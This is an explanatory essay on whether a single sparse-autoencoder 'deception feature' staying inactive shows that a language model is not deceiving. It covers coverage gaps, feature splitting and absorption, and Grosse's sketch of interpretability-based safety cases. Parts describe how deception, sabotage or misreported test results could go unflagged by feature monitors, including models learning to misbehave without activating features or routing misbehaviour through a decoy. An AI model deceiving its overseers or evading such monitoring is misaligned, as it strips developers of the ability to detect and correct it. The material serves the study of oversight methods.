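# Does a single sparse-autoencoder feature capture the whole of a safety-relevant concept?

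## What does it mean to say that a deception feature stayed inactive?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites a language model's internal state as a short list of active units, called features, picked from a dictionary that can contain millions. Many features respond to one recognisable kind of text, and people name them after it, so a dictionary may contain a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, another for errors in code and another for deception. The deception feature interests developers because it might reveal deception even when a model's outputs look honest.

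Suppose a developer monitors the deception feature through a month of use and it never fires. The developer can then make an *inactivity claim*: the tracked feature did not fire on these inputs. The claim is easy to check as a statement about one unit in a dictionary, but it matters because of what it suggests about deception itself, a concept that long predates SAEs. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, warn that safety guarantees built on incomplete understanding may fail unexpectedly. For an inactivity claim, we can write down exactly what the understanding leaves out.

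### Concepts as directions

A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every token, each layer of the model produces an activation, a long list of numbers that can be pictured as an arrow in a space with one dimension per number. According to the linear representation hypothesis, which underlies most work on SAEs, a concept corresponds to a direction in that space, and the further the arrow reaches along the direction, the more strongly the concept is present. The dot product of the direction $v$ and the activation $x$, written $v \cdot x$, measures this by multiplying the two entry by entry and adding up the results.

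If the directions for different concepts were perpendicular, the reading for one concept would not be affected by the others. But a space of 512 dimensions can hold only 512 mutually perpendicular directions, and models seem to represent far more concepts than that. *Towards monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) describes decomposing a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the model uses directions that overlap slightly. The overlap causes little interference because most concepts are absent from most text.

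*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with three concepts whose directions lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart. If only one concept is present, with strength $t$, the reading along its own direction is $t$ and the reading along each of the others is $-t/2$. Setting negative readings to zero then gives the correct strength for all three concepts, even though they are stored in two dimensions. But if all three are present in equal strength, they cancel, and the activation is the same as if none were present. Even without complete cancellation, a reading along one direction picks up some of its neighbours, which Shi and colleagues call cross-talk.

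### From activations to features and back

An SAE is an attempt to undo the packing. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three of them on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, at the time one of Anthropic's production models, and their equations are a standard form. An encoder computes a value for each feature $i$:

$$f_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + c_i)$$

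Training sets the weights $w_i$ and the offset $c_i$. ReLU turns any negative number into zero, so a feature is either silent or positive. A decoder then rebuilds the activation from the features that fired:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction that belongs to feature $i$, scaled to length one, and $b$ is a constant. Training minimises the average of

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

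The squared term penalises poor reconstruction. The sparsity term, weighted by $\lambda$, penalises feature activity, which pushes the SAE to account for each activation with few features. The reconstruction error, $e = x - \hat{x}$, is the part of the activation that the decoder does not recover.

The three SAEs had dictionary sizes of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token (this average is the SAE's L0), and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance of the activations. So up to 35% of the variance was in $e$, which no feature represents.

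Nothing in this training singles out deception. People or another language model name each feature afterwards by looking at the text on which it fires and describing what the examples have in common. To support the names of a few example features, Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus score, from 0 to 3, how well the description fitted the activating text. They also changed the features' values to see whether the model's behaviour changed to match. High scores mean that the concept tends to be present when the feature fires, and a matching change in behaviour means that the feature can influence the output. Neither result shows whether the concept is also present in text where the feature stays inactive.

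That gap calls for two separate quantities:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{firings with the concept present}}{\text{all firings}} \qquad \text{coverage} = \frac{\text{occurrences on which the feature fires}}{\text{all occurrences of the concept}}$$

On a labelled test set, coverage is what statisticians call recall. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 passages, 100 are deceptive. The tracked feature fires on 50 passages, 45 of them deceptive. Its precision is therefore 90%, and anyone who browses the passages it fires on will think "deception" is an accurate name. But its coverage is 45%, so it misses more than half of the deceptive passages. Precision matters for interpreting the feature when it fires, but the inactivity claim depends entirely on coverage.

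Both numbers also depend on what counts as an occurrence of deception. Templeton and colleagues warn against reading too much into the existence of deception features, since knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different. Safety arguments are nearly always about the model's own conduct, but a feature that fires on newspaper reports of fraud may have excellent precision for "text about deception" and very poor precision for "the model is deceiving its user".

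### What silence leaves standing

Suppose that deception does have a direction, $v$. By the definition of the error, $x = b + \sum_i f_i d_i + e$, with nothing left over. Take the dot product of both sides with $v$:

$$v \cdot x = \sum_i f_i\,(v \cdot d_i) + v \cdot b + v \cdot e$$

This is plain algebra. It holds exactly, for any SAE of this form, however well or badly trained. Now pull the tracked feature, $t$, out of the sum:

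$$v \cdot x = f_t\,(v \cdot d_t) + \sum_{i \neq t} f_i\,(v \cdot d_i) + v \cdot b + v \cdot e$$

Saying that a deception feature stayed inactive means that $f_t = 0$, which removes one term from the sparse autoencoder's decomposition of the activation. The other features and the error can still carry any amount of the concept.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose activations have three entries, the deception direction is $v = (1, 0, 0)$, and the constant is $b = (0.1, 0, 0)$. The dictionary holds a deception feature with direction $(0.8, 0.6, 0)$, a narrower feature for forged invoices with direction $(0.6, 0, 0.8)$, and a feature for formal letters with direction $(0, 1, 0)$, which does not overlap with $v$. Two deceptive passages contribute to the reading as follows.

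| Contribution to the deception reading (invented numbers) | Passage A | Passage B |
|---|---|---|
| Tracked deception feature | 5 × 0.8 = 4.0 | 0 × 0.8 = 0 |
| Forged-invoice feature | 0 × 0.6 = 0 | 5 × 0.6 = 3.0 |
| Formal-letter feature | 1 × 0 = 0 | 2 × 0 = 0 |
| Constant | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Reconstruction error | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Total reading, $v \cdot x$ | 4.3 | 4.3 |

The deception reading is the same in both passages, but a monitor on the tracked feature registers 5 for passage A and 0 for passage B.

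The feature can be inactive on B, even though B's activation reaches just as far in the deception direction as A's, because the encoder's weights are separate from the decoder's directions and respond to the whole activation. Suppose the activations, with their remaining entries filled in, are (4.3, 4.1, −0.1) for A and (4.3, 1.6, 4.3) for B, and the tracked feature has encoder weights (0.8, 0.6, −1) and offset −1. The encoder then yields 5.0 for A and −0.9 for B, which ReLU turns into zero. The weight of −1 applies to the third entry, where the forged-invoice direction is strong, so forged invoices switch the deception feature off. The sparsity term can favour this arrangement because the penalty is smaller for one active feature than for two. Larger dictionaries tend to break a general feature into narrower ones (feature splitting), and a general feature can remain in the dictionary but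 stay inactive where a narrower one carries its concept (feature absorption).

The same table shows the effect of ablation, which means forcing the tracked feature to zero. The reading for passage A drops from 4.3 to 0.3, while the reading for passage B does not change because the feature was already inactive there. An ablation that works on A is therefore no evidence about B.

The identity has limits, some of which leave room for the inactivity claim to be true. It shows what may remain when the tracked feature is inactive, but in a particular case the other terms may be zero or negative. Some of what remains may be cross-talk that doesn't reflect deception. A high reading also means only that the concept can be read from the activation, not that the model uses it. Shi and colleagues point out that a linear readout can recover a broad range of properties even from networks with random, untrained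 weights. In practice, $v$ is also an estimate, usually from a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns one direction from labelled activations.

The largest assumption is that the concept is linear. Shi and colleagues describe evidence that models represent days and months as circles, which need two dimensions, although others dispute that interpretation. They also analyze a case where two rare concepts share a single dimension with opposite signs. The best linear decoder recovers half the variance of each concept, however rare they are, while a decoder with a ReLU recovers nearly all of it. If deception is like that, $v \cdot x$ can be low while the concept is present, and the calculation above misses even more than the inactive feature does.

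### Safety cases

Researchers once hoped that SAEs would help achieve enumerative safety, which means listing all of a model's features and using that list to guarantee that the model will not do dangerous things such as deceive. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) describes this as an "ambitious dream" of the field. Checking that a deception feature stayed inactive requires only that one feature. But concluding that the concept of deception was therefore absent requires knowing where else the model could represent it, which comes close to requiring the complete list.

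Inactivity claims matter most when someone wants to base a decision on them, most naturally in a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. It usually starts with a top-level claim, breaks it into narrower claims and supports those with test results or other data. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the practice to the British nuclear industry, which formally introduced it in 1965. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) extends it to companies that train the most capable models, which it says should be able to explain why they think a system poses no unacceptable risk.

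Feakins and colleagues, who come from safety engineering, think safety cases lost a good deal when they were adapted for AI. AI safety cases tend to justify only a system's release, while a proper safety case follows the system from design to retirement. The researchers also criticise a published AI framework in which claims rest directly on evidence, with no argument connecting the two. That criticism applies with some force to a deception feature that stayed inactive. The log of zeros is evidence, but without an argument about how much of deception the feature covers, it does little to support the claim that the model did not deceive.

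### Grosse's sketch

*Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components*, which Roger Grosse published on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* in November 2024, includes the best-known attempt to build a safety case on SAE features. ASL stands for AI Safety Level, a grade of risk in Anthropic's safety policy. For weak models, a developer can argue that the model lacks the ability to cause a catastrophe. Grosse asked what could replace that argument once a model is capable of sabotage, such as working against its developer or undermining its overseers. One sketch relies on mechanistic interpretability, another on restricting and monitoring the model (AI control), and the third on studying whether the model's training rewards deception.

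In the interpretability sketch, the developer trains an SAE or something similar and looks for "features of high concern", such as one for the intent to carry out a harmful plan. The developer finds candidates by using automated descriptions of features and by checking which features fire when someone instructs or perturbs the model to be misaligned. Features of medium concern are a problem only in some contexts, but features of high concern should almost never fire in deployment. If they fire more than a handful of times, the developer withdraws the model and goes back to a weaker one. To check the method, one team deliberately builds models that misbehave, known as model organisms, and another tries to catch them using the features. The developer also has to keep the features out of the training objective, since training against them could teach the model to misbehave without activating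 them.

Anthropic's *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components* describes its contents as hypothetical and "not official policies or predictions", and states that none of the three sketches fully succeeds in addressing the risk of sabotage. It acknowledges, among other weaknesses, that reliable features of high concern are hard to identify and that features may not cleanly separate harmful contexts from harmless ones. The company's later work was broader in scope. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the models then in use and judged the risk from misaligned autonomous action to be very low but not fully negligible. In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Bowman (2025) recalled that work on real deployments exposed constraints that the hypothetical exercises had missed.

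### Must the feature fire?

The interpretability sketch includes the strong premise that the model will be unable to commit sabotage or undermine oversight without triggering the feature-based monitoring. For this to be true, the monitored features must have close to full coverage of sabotage.

This is less demanding than it may sound, because sabotage usually takes many tokens and the feature has to fire only once to raise the alarm. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a feature fires on just 5% of the tokens in a harmful session, independently from one token to the next. The chance that it never fires over 100 such tokens is 0.95 to the power of 100, or about 0.6%. This result depends on the tokens being independent. In the invoice example they aren't, because the feature is silent due to the subject of the passage, and it would stay silent through 100 tokens about forged invoices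 as surely as through one.

Critics of the sketch questioned the evidence for the premise, which comes largely from ablation. If switching off a feature stops a model organism from misbehaving, the feature contributed to that misbehaviour, but this doesn't show that sabotage requires the feature. Another combination of features might produce sabotage, the search may have missed a relevant feature, or the mechanism may not consist of features at all. The critics also expected the evidence to weaken as more capable models find more ways to do harm. The identity supports their logical point, because the premise covers every term on untested cases, while an ablation removes one term on the cases tested.

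An inactive deception feature can reasonably count as evidence that a model isn't deceiving, but not as proof. One commenter in the same discussion imagined a feature that proves necessary for misbehaviour in every case across a diverse and realistic set of model organisms, and that researchers found with very little tuning on those cases. The commenter estimated that such a feature would have a better than 80% chance of catching any particular attempt by a scheming ASL-4 model, and that, combined with convincing proof and a shutdown, this would cut the risk from the deployment more than fivefold. This seems the right kind of claim to make, since it estimates how much imperfect coverage would reduce the risk. The commenter also doubted that anyone would find such a feature, worried about false alarms, and noted that model organisms might conspire to route their misbehaviour through a decoy.

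The interpretability researcher Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill argued that an SAE may not learn the features of high concern, because it generally learns only features that occur in its training data, and these features, by definition, almost never fire in ordinary use. Goldowsky-Dill considered several ways around this. One could train the SAE on the base model, before safety training, and hope that the features carry over. One could also collect activations on transcripts of harmful behaviour that the model did not write. Prompting the model to misbehave cannot be enough, since a model fit for release should refuse to do catastrophic things even when instructed to. Perturbing the model's activations might work, but it is unclear how features from a perturbed model would apply to the normal one.

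Medium-concern features looked easier to Goldowsky-Dill. A model may lie harmlessly while playing a crooked car salesman, and a deception feature learned there might also fire when the model falsely claims that backdoored code is safe, though someone would have to test this. Every approach depends on features carrying over from the setting where the SAE learned them to the model's own behavior in deployment. Goldowsky-Dill thought one could gather enough evidence to call that likely, but hardly enough for high confidence.

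Grosse agreed that the search was an open problem and might not succeed. Grosse added that it could be very hard to find individual features that indicate malign behaviour well enough, in which case the safety case might use circuits (groups of features that work together) or a rule that combines several features. Grosse's example was an alarm that goes off when a feature for harmful intent fires but the features that attribute the thought to a fictional character do not.

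That makes the sketch less reliant on a single feature, but the example improves precision rather than coverage. Each added condition can only reduce the number of cases that trigger the alarm. The rule no longer flags the novelist's villain, but it also misses a real plan that happens to activate a fiction feature. To improve coverage, the alarm would have to sound when any one of several features fires, which would cause more false alarms. Those features would have to include the forged-invoice feature, and whoever writes the rule would have to know that it represents part of the concept.

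## Why does one concept end up spread over several features?

The forged-invoice feature is an invented example of one of the oldest findings about SAEs. In 2023, researchers at Anthropic trained SAEs of several sizes on the same 512-neuron layer and looked at features for base64, a code that writes arbitrary data as strings of letters and digits. The SAE with 512 features had a single base64 feature, which seemed to fire on every token of such strings. The SAE with 4,096 features had three, and the one with 16,384 had many more, an effect the researchers called feature splitting.

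Two of the three features were easy to interpret because one fired mostly on letters and the other mostly on digits. The third was harder to interpret until the researchers noticed that it responded strongly to a token that encodes six spaces in a row. It fired on base64 strings that decode to readable text. Together, the three seemed to fire wherever the single feature had. But someone who had only the larger SAE and found only the letters feature could easily have named it "base64" and missed the digits.

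Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, define splitting in terms of sets. For them a concept is the set of inputs to which it applies, and a feature is the set of inputs on which it fires. Let $S$ be the set for a broad feature in a small SAE, and $S_1, \dots, S_r$ the sets for narrower features in a larger one. Splitting then means

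$$S \approx S_1 \cup S_2 \cup \dots \cup S_r, \qquad S_j \cap S_l \approx \varnothing \ \text{ for } j \neq l$$

Together, the narrower features cover the inputs where the broad one fired, but they rarely fire on the same input. Sparsity keeps such overlap low, since it would mean many active features at once. Because the features overlap so little, their coverages add up. If the three base64 features covered 55%, 25% and 20% of base64 tokens (invented shares), tracking all three would cover every base64 token, while tracking only one would cover at most 55%.

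Real splits are messier than this. SAEs of different sizes come from separate training runs, so the narrow sets need not fit inside the broad one, and none of these sets has to match a human concept. Zhang and colleagues examined 36 SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. For each letter of the alphabet, they picked the most selective feature that fires on at least 70% of the tokens starting with that letter. Only 5% of these features came close to matching their letter. Most were too broad. For example, the one for "b" also fired on "getBean" and "listBox".

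### A broad concept divides into kinds

In a standard example, separate features for commas, periods and question marks may replace a single feature for punctuation. According to *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), this may leave no feature for the general category, even if that category is what matters for the model's behaviour.

A small calculation shows why training spreads one concept over several features. Suppose the activation for a comma has two perpendicular parts, one of length 4 that all punctuation shares and one of length 3 that only commas have. Suppose question marks have the same structure, with their own specific part in place of the comma's. An SAE could represent the two marks in three ways.

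| Dictionary (invented numbers) | Active features per mark | Total feature activity | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One punctuation feature | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| A punctuation feature, plus one for each mark's own part | 2 | 4 + 3 = 7 | 0 |
| One complete feature for each mark | 1 | √(4² + 3²) = 5 | 0 |

The bottom row reconstructs the activations as well as the middle row, with less activity and one fewer feature in the dictionary. A person would probably still choose the middle row, which keeps a general feature and adds the detail. A very small SAE may have room only for the top row, but in a larger one the sparsity term favours the bottom row, where no feature fires on punctuation in general. *C²R* (2026) proves for two features that, at equal reconstruction quality, the usual sparsity rules strictly favour splitting and absorption over the clean decomposition. The proof covers both a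 penalty on total activity, as in the table, and a fixed limit on the number of active features.

The number of features a concept is split into is weak evidence of its importance to the model. Squared error gives most weight to directions along which activations vary a lot, even if the variation doesn't affect the output. Shi and colleagues describe an ordinary SAE that had 593 features clustered around one such direction, while an SAE trained to preserve both the model's output and its later activations had two. After the first token, replacing the model's values along that direction barely changed its output.

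There is also no clear point at which features stop splitting. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) gives a reason to doubt the Anthropic team's conjecture that an unlimited dictionary would return an idealised set of features, which smaller dictionaries only summarise. When a layer that only applies a linear map is decomposed with a transcoder, a relative of the SAE that predicts a layer's output from its input, one can keep improving the training loss by adding ever rarer and more specific features. Similar arguments apply to nonlinear layers. If this is right, nobody can count the "true" kinds of deception by training a large enough SAE and listing its features.

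### Features for combinations

An SAE may split a concept into parts that a person would not think to list. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of a model that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE could learn six features, one for each colour and one for each shape, and a blue square would activate two of them. A larger SAE could learn nine features, one for each combination of colour and shape, and a blue square would activate only one. The nine-feature dictionary is sparser, so training can favour it even when colour and shape are unrelated.

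The larger SAE splits "blue" across its features for blue circles, blue squares and blue triangles, and has no feature for blue alone. If the shapes are equally common, each feature covers a third of the concept. With ten colours and ten shapes, the choice would be between 20 separate colour and shape features and 100 combined ones, and each combined feature would cover a tenth of its colour.

This makes it hard to assemble a complete list of deception features. An auditor can work through the recognised kinds of deception, such as false statements, misleading omissions and forged documents. But a large dictionary might also divide deception by language, subject or text format, and an auditor is unlikely to look for a feature for deceptive statements in Spanish customer-service emails.

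Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations in a real dictionary. They used a *meta-SAE*, an SAE trained on the decoder directions of another SAE instead of on a model's activations. Their main experiment started from an SAE with 49,152 features for GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model. They trained the meta-SAE to reconstruct each feature's direction from about four of only 2,304 meta-features.

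A feature for Albert Einstein split into meta-features for science and scientists, famous people, Germany, space and astronomy, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. A feature for rugby had meta-features for sports, Ireland, and words starting with R. A feature for the Android operating system split into mobile phones, operating systems, and Californian cities.

It is easy to read too much into lists like these, so Leask and colleagues tested whether a feature can be identified from its meta-features. They gave GPT-4o-mini the descriptions of a feature's meta-features and asked it to pick that feature's description out of five. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 randomly sampled features, compared with 20% expected by chance. The meta-features also resembled the features of an ordinary SAE of about the same size. When the researchers replaced the meta-features with the nearest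 ordinary features and retrained the encoder, the reconstruction got only slightly worse.

However, the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance of the feature directions, so the list leaves out much of what makes up the Einstein feature. Leask and colleagues also studied only two language models, and no SAEs as large as those used on Claude 3 Sonnet.

Even so, the Einstein feature looks comparable to the forged-invoice feature, since part of its direction seems to belong to a broader concept, "German". This suggests that an audit could use a meta-SAE to find a meta-feature that resembles deception, then list every feature that contains it. The list would be a good start, but it might be incomplete because 45% of the variance is unexplained.

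### Concepts that vary by degree

Temperature and age vary continuously, unlike colours and shapes, which come in separate values. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) studies how SAEs represent concepts like these, whose values lie along a curve or surface in activation space, called a manifold.

They examined nine concepts in layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta: colour, temperature, age, geographical location, day of the week, year, formality, sentence length and political bias. For temperature, they ran the model on sentences such as "Today it's 70 degrees Fahrenheit outside", varying the number, and recorded the activation at the last token. Days of the week formed a circle, and years a helix. For several of these shapes, moving an activation along the shape changed the model's output smoothly, so those shapes affect the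 model's behaviour and aren't just a product of the plotting method.

An SAE can represent a manifold in several ways. In the simplest, which Bhalla and colleagues call *capture*, a small fixed group of features represents the whole manifold. For a circle, two features can be enough, with activation values that change with position on the circle. In *shattering*, each feature fires on its own patch of the manifold, and another starts where it stops. In *dilution*, many features fire on overlapping parts, and no small group represents the whole manifold.

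The researchers first built artificial data from 48 known shapes, with four present in each input. SAEs captured the shapes best when allowed about four active features. The researchers then trained five types of SAE on the Llama activations, with dictionaries of 32,768 or 65,536 features, and kept those that explained more than 85% of the variance. For each concept, they added features one by one, starting with the most useful, and measured how well the selected features reconstructed the shape. The reconstruction kept improving well past the number of features that capture would need, which indicated dilution on average across concepts and SAE types.

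Most of the SAEs represented years with some features that tracked the last digit, each firing on every tenth year, and others that carried information about the decade. Someone who monitored one of the digit features as "the year feature" would catch roughly one year in ten. The SAE may still preserve the concept very well, because the features jointly carry the information.

It is hard to identify all the features that share a concept. Bhalla and colleagues tried grouping features with similar decoder directions, but this failed for colours, days and temperatures, because features on neighbouring stretches of a curve need not point in similar directions. Two measures based on firing patterns worked better. The first was how often one feature fires given that another does. The second was a statistical model that estimates how strongly each pair of features tends to fire together or separately,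 once everything else is accounted for. A strong tendency to fire separately counts as evidence that two features belong together, because features that divide up one concept fire on different inputs. The model also found an unexpected group that tracked the degree of uncertainty in scientific measurements. But Bhalla and colleagues describe recovering groups after training as "possible but unreliable", since many features respond to a mixture of things.

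The nine concepts did not include deception, and whether it forms a manifold is an open question. The most similar of the nine are formality and political bias, which vary by degree in ordinary prose. If deception also varies by degree, from tactful omission to outright lie, a feature that researchers found by showing the model blatant lies could fail to activate on half-truths.

### Detecting a split

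Labelled examples allow a more direct search for the parts of a concept. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) used the first letter of a token as their test concept, because a token's spelling determines its correct label. They worked with Gemma-2-2B and Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs from Google DeepMind.

Their tool is the k-sparse probe, a classifier that may use only $k$ features. They first train a probe on all the features, with a penalty that pushes most weights towards zero, and keep the $k$ features with the largest weights. A second probe, trained on those $k$ alone, then predicts whether a token starts with the letter. They score it with F1, which combines precision and coverage:

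$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{coverage}}{\text{precision} + \text{coverage}}$$

Adding another feature should raise the F1 score clearly if the concept has split, but only slightly if one feature already covers it. Chanin and colleagues count a split whenever F1 rises by more than 0.03. They chose that threshold after inspecting cases, in which real splits raised F1 by 0.05 to 0.1.

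The concept "starts with the letter L" can be split across two features. In an SAE on the model's earliest layer, with about 16,000 features and an L0 of 105, feature 7112 fires on tokens that start with a lowercase "l", and feature 7657 fires on tokens that start with an uppercase "L". The probe's F1 for L rose sharply when it could use two features instead of one. For the letter N, adding a second feature left F1 roughly unchanged. Across the collection of SAEs, splits were more frequent in the sparser ones.

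The F1 threshold works for a concept split into two large halves but can miss small parts. Suppose precision is perfect and the main feature covers 95% of a concept. Its F1 is 0.974, so adding a feature for the remaining 5% raises the score by only 0.026, and the test detects no split. Now suppose the main feature covers half of the concept and fifty small features cover 1% each. Adding any one of them raises F1 only from 0.667 to 0.676, so the test again detects no split, although the main feature misses half of all cases. A concept spread over many features could easily look like this. For a safety claim, it is better to keep adding features and measure coverage than to stop at the first small increase in F1. F1 can also rise because an extra feature helps the probe reject false positives, which doesn't reveal a new part of the concept.

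### Tracking every part, or only one

Chanin and colleagues don't think splitting is necessarily a problem. Both L features are easy to find, and for some purposes a pair is more useful than a single feature. Splitting also isn't necessarily a problem for a claim that a concept is inactive, provided that the monitor tracks all the features the concept is split into and raises an alarm when any of them fires.

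An alarm that goes off when either of two features fires can catch more deceptive passages with little loss of precision. In another invented example, a test set contains 100 deceptive passages. One feature fires on 60 passages, 54 of them deceptive, so its precision is 90% and its coverage is 54%. The other fires on 40 different passages, 32 of them deceptive, so its precision is 80% and its coverage is 32%. The combined alarm goes off 100 times and is right 86 times, so its precision and coverage are both 86%. The coverages add up because the features fire on different passages, and the combined precision is an average of the two precisions, weighted by how often each feature fires.

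Requiring the features to fire together would make them worse at detecting the concept. Zhang and colleagues tested such rules on image classes and on sentences from Yelp reviews, and in very sparse SAEs the F1 score typically fell as they added features.

If the developer tracks only one part of a concept, the feature's inactivity is evidence only about that part. Suppose someone finds feature 7112, sees that it fires on "latter" and "li", and names it "starts with L". The feature doesn't fire on a document typed entirely in capitals, however many words begin with L. From the log, we could fairly conclude that no token starts with a lowercase l, but not that no token starts with L, as the feature's name suggests.

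A coverage figure from a test set doesn't fully fix this, because it depends on the mix of cases. In the example above, the first feature covers 54% of the deceptive passages. If the kind of deception it detects is only a tenth as common a share of deception in deployment as in the test, coverage falls to around 5%, even though the model and the SAE haven't changed. Tracking both features protects against a shift from one kind of deception to the other, but not against a shift towards deception like that in the remaining 14 passages, where neither feature fires.

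## Why does a feature stay silent on cases it seems to cover?

Chanin and colleagues found that a feature in Gemma-2-2B for words starting with S fires on most of them but not on "short". They named this effect feature absorption, because a narrower feature takes over the general concept on the missing cases. An auditor who knows about splitting might guess that a feature for words starting with L comes in capital and lowercase versions, but hardly anyone would guess that the S feature skips "short". Chanin and colleagues single out deceptive behaviour as an area where absorption matters, because people need to be confident that a feature tracks the whole behaviour.

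Absorption is a bigger problem than a clean split for claims that rest on a feature being inactive. A close look at the lowercase feature shows that it doesn't cover capitals, but a feature with absorbed cases looks complete because the missing cases never appear in the text used to name it.

### How training produces the gap

Suppose two concepts have perpendicular directions, $p$ and $c$, each of length one. The general concept $p$ often occurs alone, but the specific concept $c$ occurs only with $p$. An activation that contains either concept is therefore $p$ or $p + c$.

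Most people would design a dictionary with one feature for each direction. On the input $p + c$ both features fire with value 1, so the total activity is 2. Now replace the specific feature with a merged one, whose direction is $(p + c)/\sqrt{2}$ (dividing by $\sqrt{2}$ gives it length one). If only this feature fires, with value $\sqrt{2}$, the decoder returns

$$\sqrt{2} \cdot \frac{p + c}{\sqrt{2}} = p + c$$

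The reconstruction is still perfect, but the activity has dropped from 2 to about 1.41.

For this to work, the general feature has to stay off whenever the merged one fires, or the decoder would add $p$ twice. Encoder weights of $p - c$ do the job:

$$(p - c) \cdot p = 1 \qquad\qquad (p - c) \cdot (p + c) = 1 - 1 = 0$$

The merged feature can use the encoder weights $\sqrt{2}\,c$, which give 0 on $p$ and $\sqrt{2}$ on $p + c$.

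| Input | Separate features: general, specific | Total activity | With absorption: general, merged | Total activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $p$ | 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| $p + c$ | 1, 1 | 2 | 0, 1.41 | 1.41 |

In the punctuation example, every mark had its own specific feature, so the general feature had no cases left to cover and dropped out of the dictionary. Here $p$ also occurs without $c$, so the general feature survives but does not fire when $c$ is present.

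Training can reach this arrangement in small steps. Chanin and colleagues describe a family of SAEs with a parameter $\delta$ that runs from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption). The general feature has encoder weights $p - \delta c$, and the narrower feature's direction is $c + \delta p$. They prove that reconstruction is perfect at every value of $\delta$, while the total activity on $p + c$ is $2 - \delta$, which falls from 2 to 1. Their proof allows decoder directions of any length. If the directions must have length one, the activity is $(1 - \delta) + \sqrt{1 + \delta^2}$, which falls from 2 to 1.41. In both cases, every small increase in $\delta$ lowers the loss, so gradient descent can move step by step toward full absorption.

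The proof covers only SAEs of this form, so Chanin and colleagues also trained a small one to see what it would learn. They made artificial activations from four concepts with perpendicular directions in 50 dimensions and gave the SAE four features. The first concept was present in 25% of inputs and each of the others in 5%. When the concepts occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. They then made the second concept occur only with the first, still in 5% of inputs. The first feature stopped firing whenever the second concept was present, and the second feature's direction became a mixture of the two concepts. In one run, the second feature fired at 1.42, almost exactly the predicted value. The other two features didn't change.

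The general concept was present in 25% of inputs and its feature fired in 20%, with 80% coverage and 100% precision. The SAE gained surprisingly little from the feature's silence on the remaining cases, since average activity for the two concepts fell only from 0.30 to about 0.27 per input.

Absorption also occurs in SAEs without a penalty on activity. A Top-K SAE keeps the $K$ features with the highest encoder values and sets the rest to zero. Merging two features frees a place for another, which improves the reconstruction. Chanin and colleagues tested a variant that applies the limit on average over a batch, with twelve concepts and two active features per input. The specific concept was present in 60% of the cases of the general one, and the SAE showed clear absorption. If absorption is complete at that frequency, the general feature covers only 40% of the cases of its concept.

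### Deception about test results

Suppose $p$ is deception and $c$ is what distinguishes deception about test results from other deception. If one in five deceptive passages is about test results, absorption leaves the deception feature covering 80% of deceptive passages, as in the toy model. The feature has perfect precision and its name looks right, but it never fires on passages in which the model misreports a test.

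A larger dictionary has room for more merged features. If forged invoices, invented quotations and fake citations each make up another tenth of deceptive passages, and each gets a merged feature, coverage falls to 50% while precision stays at 100%.

If the dictionary has one more feature, absorption can also occur between concepts that overlap without forming a strict hierarchy, meaning that the specific concept sometimes occurs without the general one. For example, honest reports also discuss test results, so that topic can occur without deception. Let $a$ be deception and $t$ the topic of test results, again perpendicular and of length one, and let each sometimes occur alone.

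| Feature | Encoder weights | Offset | Value on $a$ | Value on $t$ | Value on $a + t$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | $a - t$ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Test results | $t - a$ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Both together | $\sqrt{2}(a + t)$ | $-\sqrt{2}$ | 0 | 0 | 1.41 |

Each input activates only one feature, and all three inputs are reconstructed without error. The third feature represents a combination, like the blue squares in the colour-and-shape example. The first looks like a deception feature, but it fires only on deception that doesn't concern test results.

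### The word "short"

Chanin and colleagues found their real example in a Gemma Scope SAE for layer 3, with about 16,000 features and an L0 of 59. They prompted the model with two solved examples (such as "tartan", which starts with T) and then asked for the first letter of a new word. They recorded the activations at that word and used them to train a linear probe for each letter. For each probe, they looked for the SAE feature whose encoder weights pointed in the most similar direction.

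The feature for S was 6510, which classifies words by whether they start with S with an F1 of 0.81. On a prompt with several S words, it fired on all except "short". The probe classifies "short" as an S word, and the model can spell it. Feature 1085 fired on "short" instead. That feature responds to variants of that one word, such as "short" and "SHORT", and an auditor would have no reason to connect it with spelling.

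Feature 1085's direction has a cosine of only 0.12 with the probe's, about a fifth of the figure for feature 6510. But feature 1085 fires about five times as strongly on "short" (presumably compared with feature 6510 on the words where it does fire), so "short" gets about as much of the S direction as other S words do. This is a real counterpart of passage B in the forged-invoice example.

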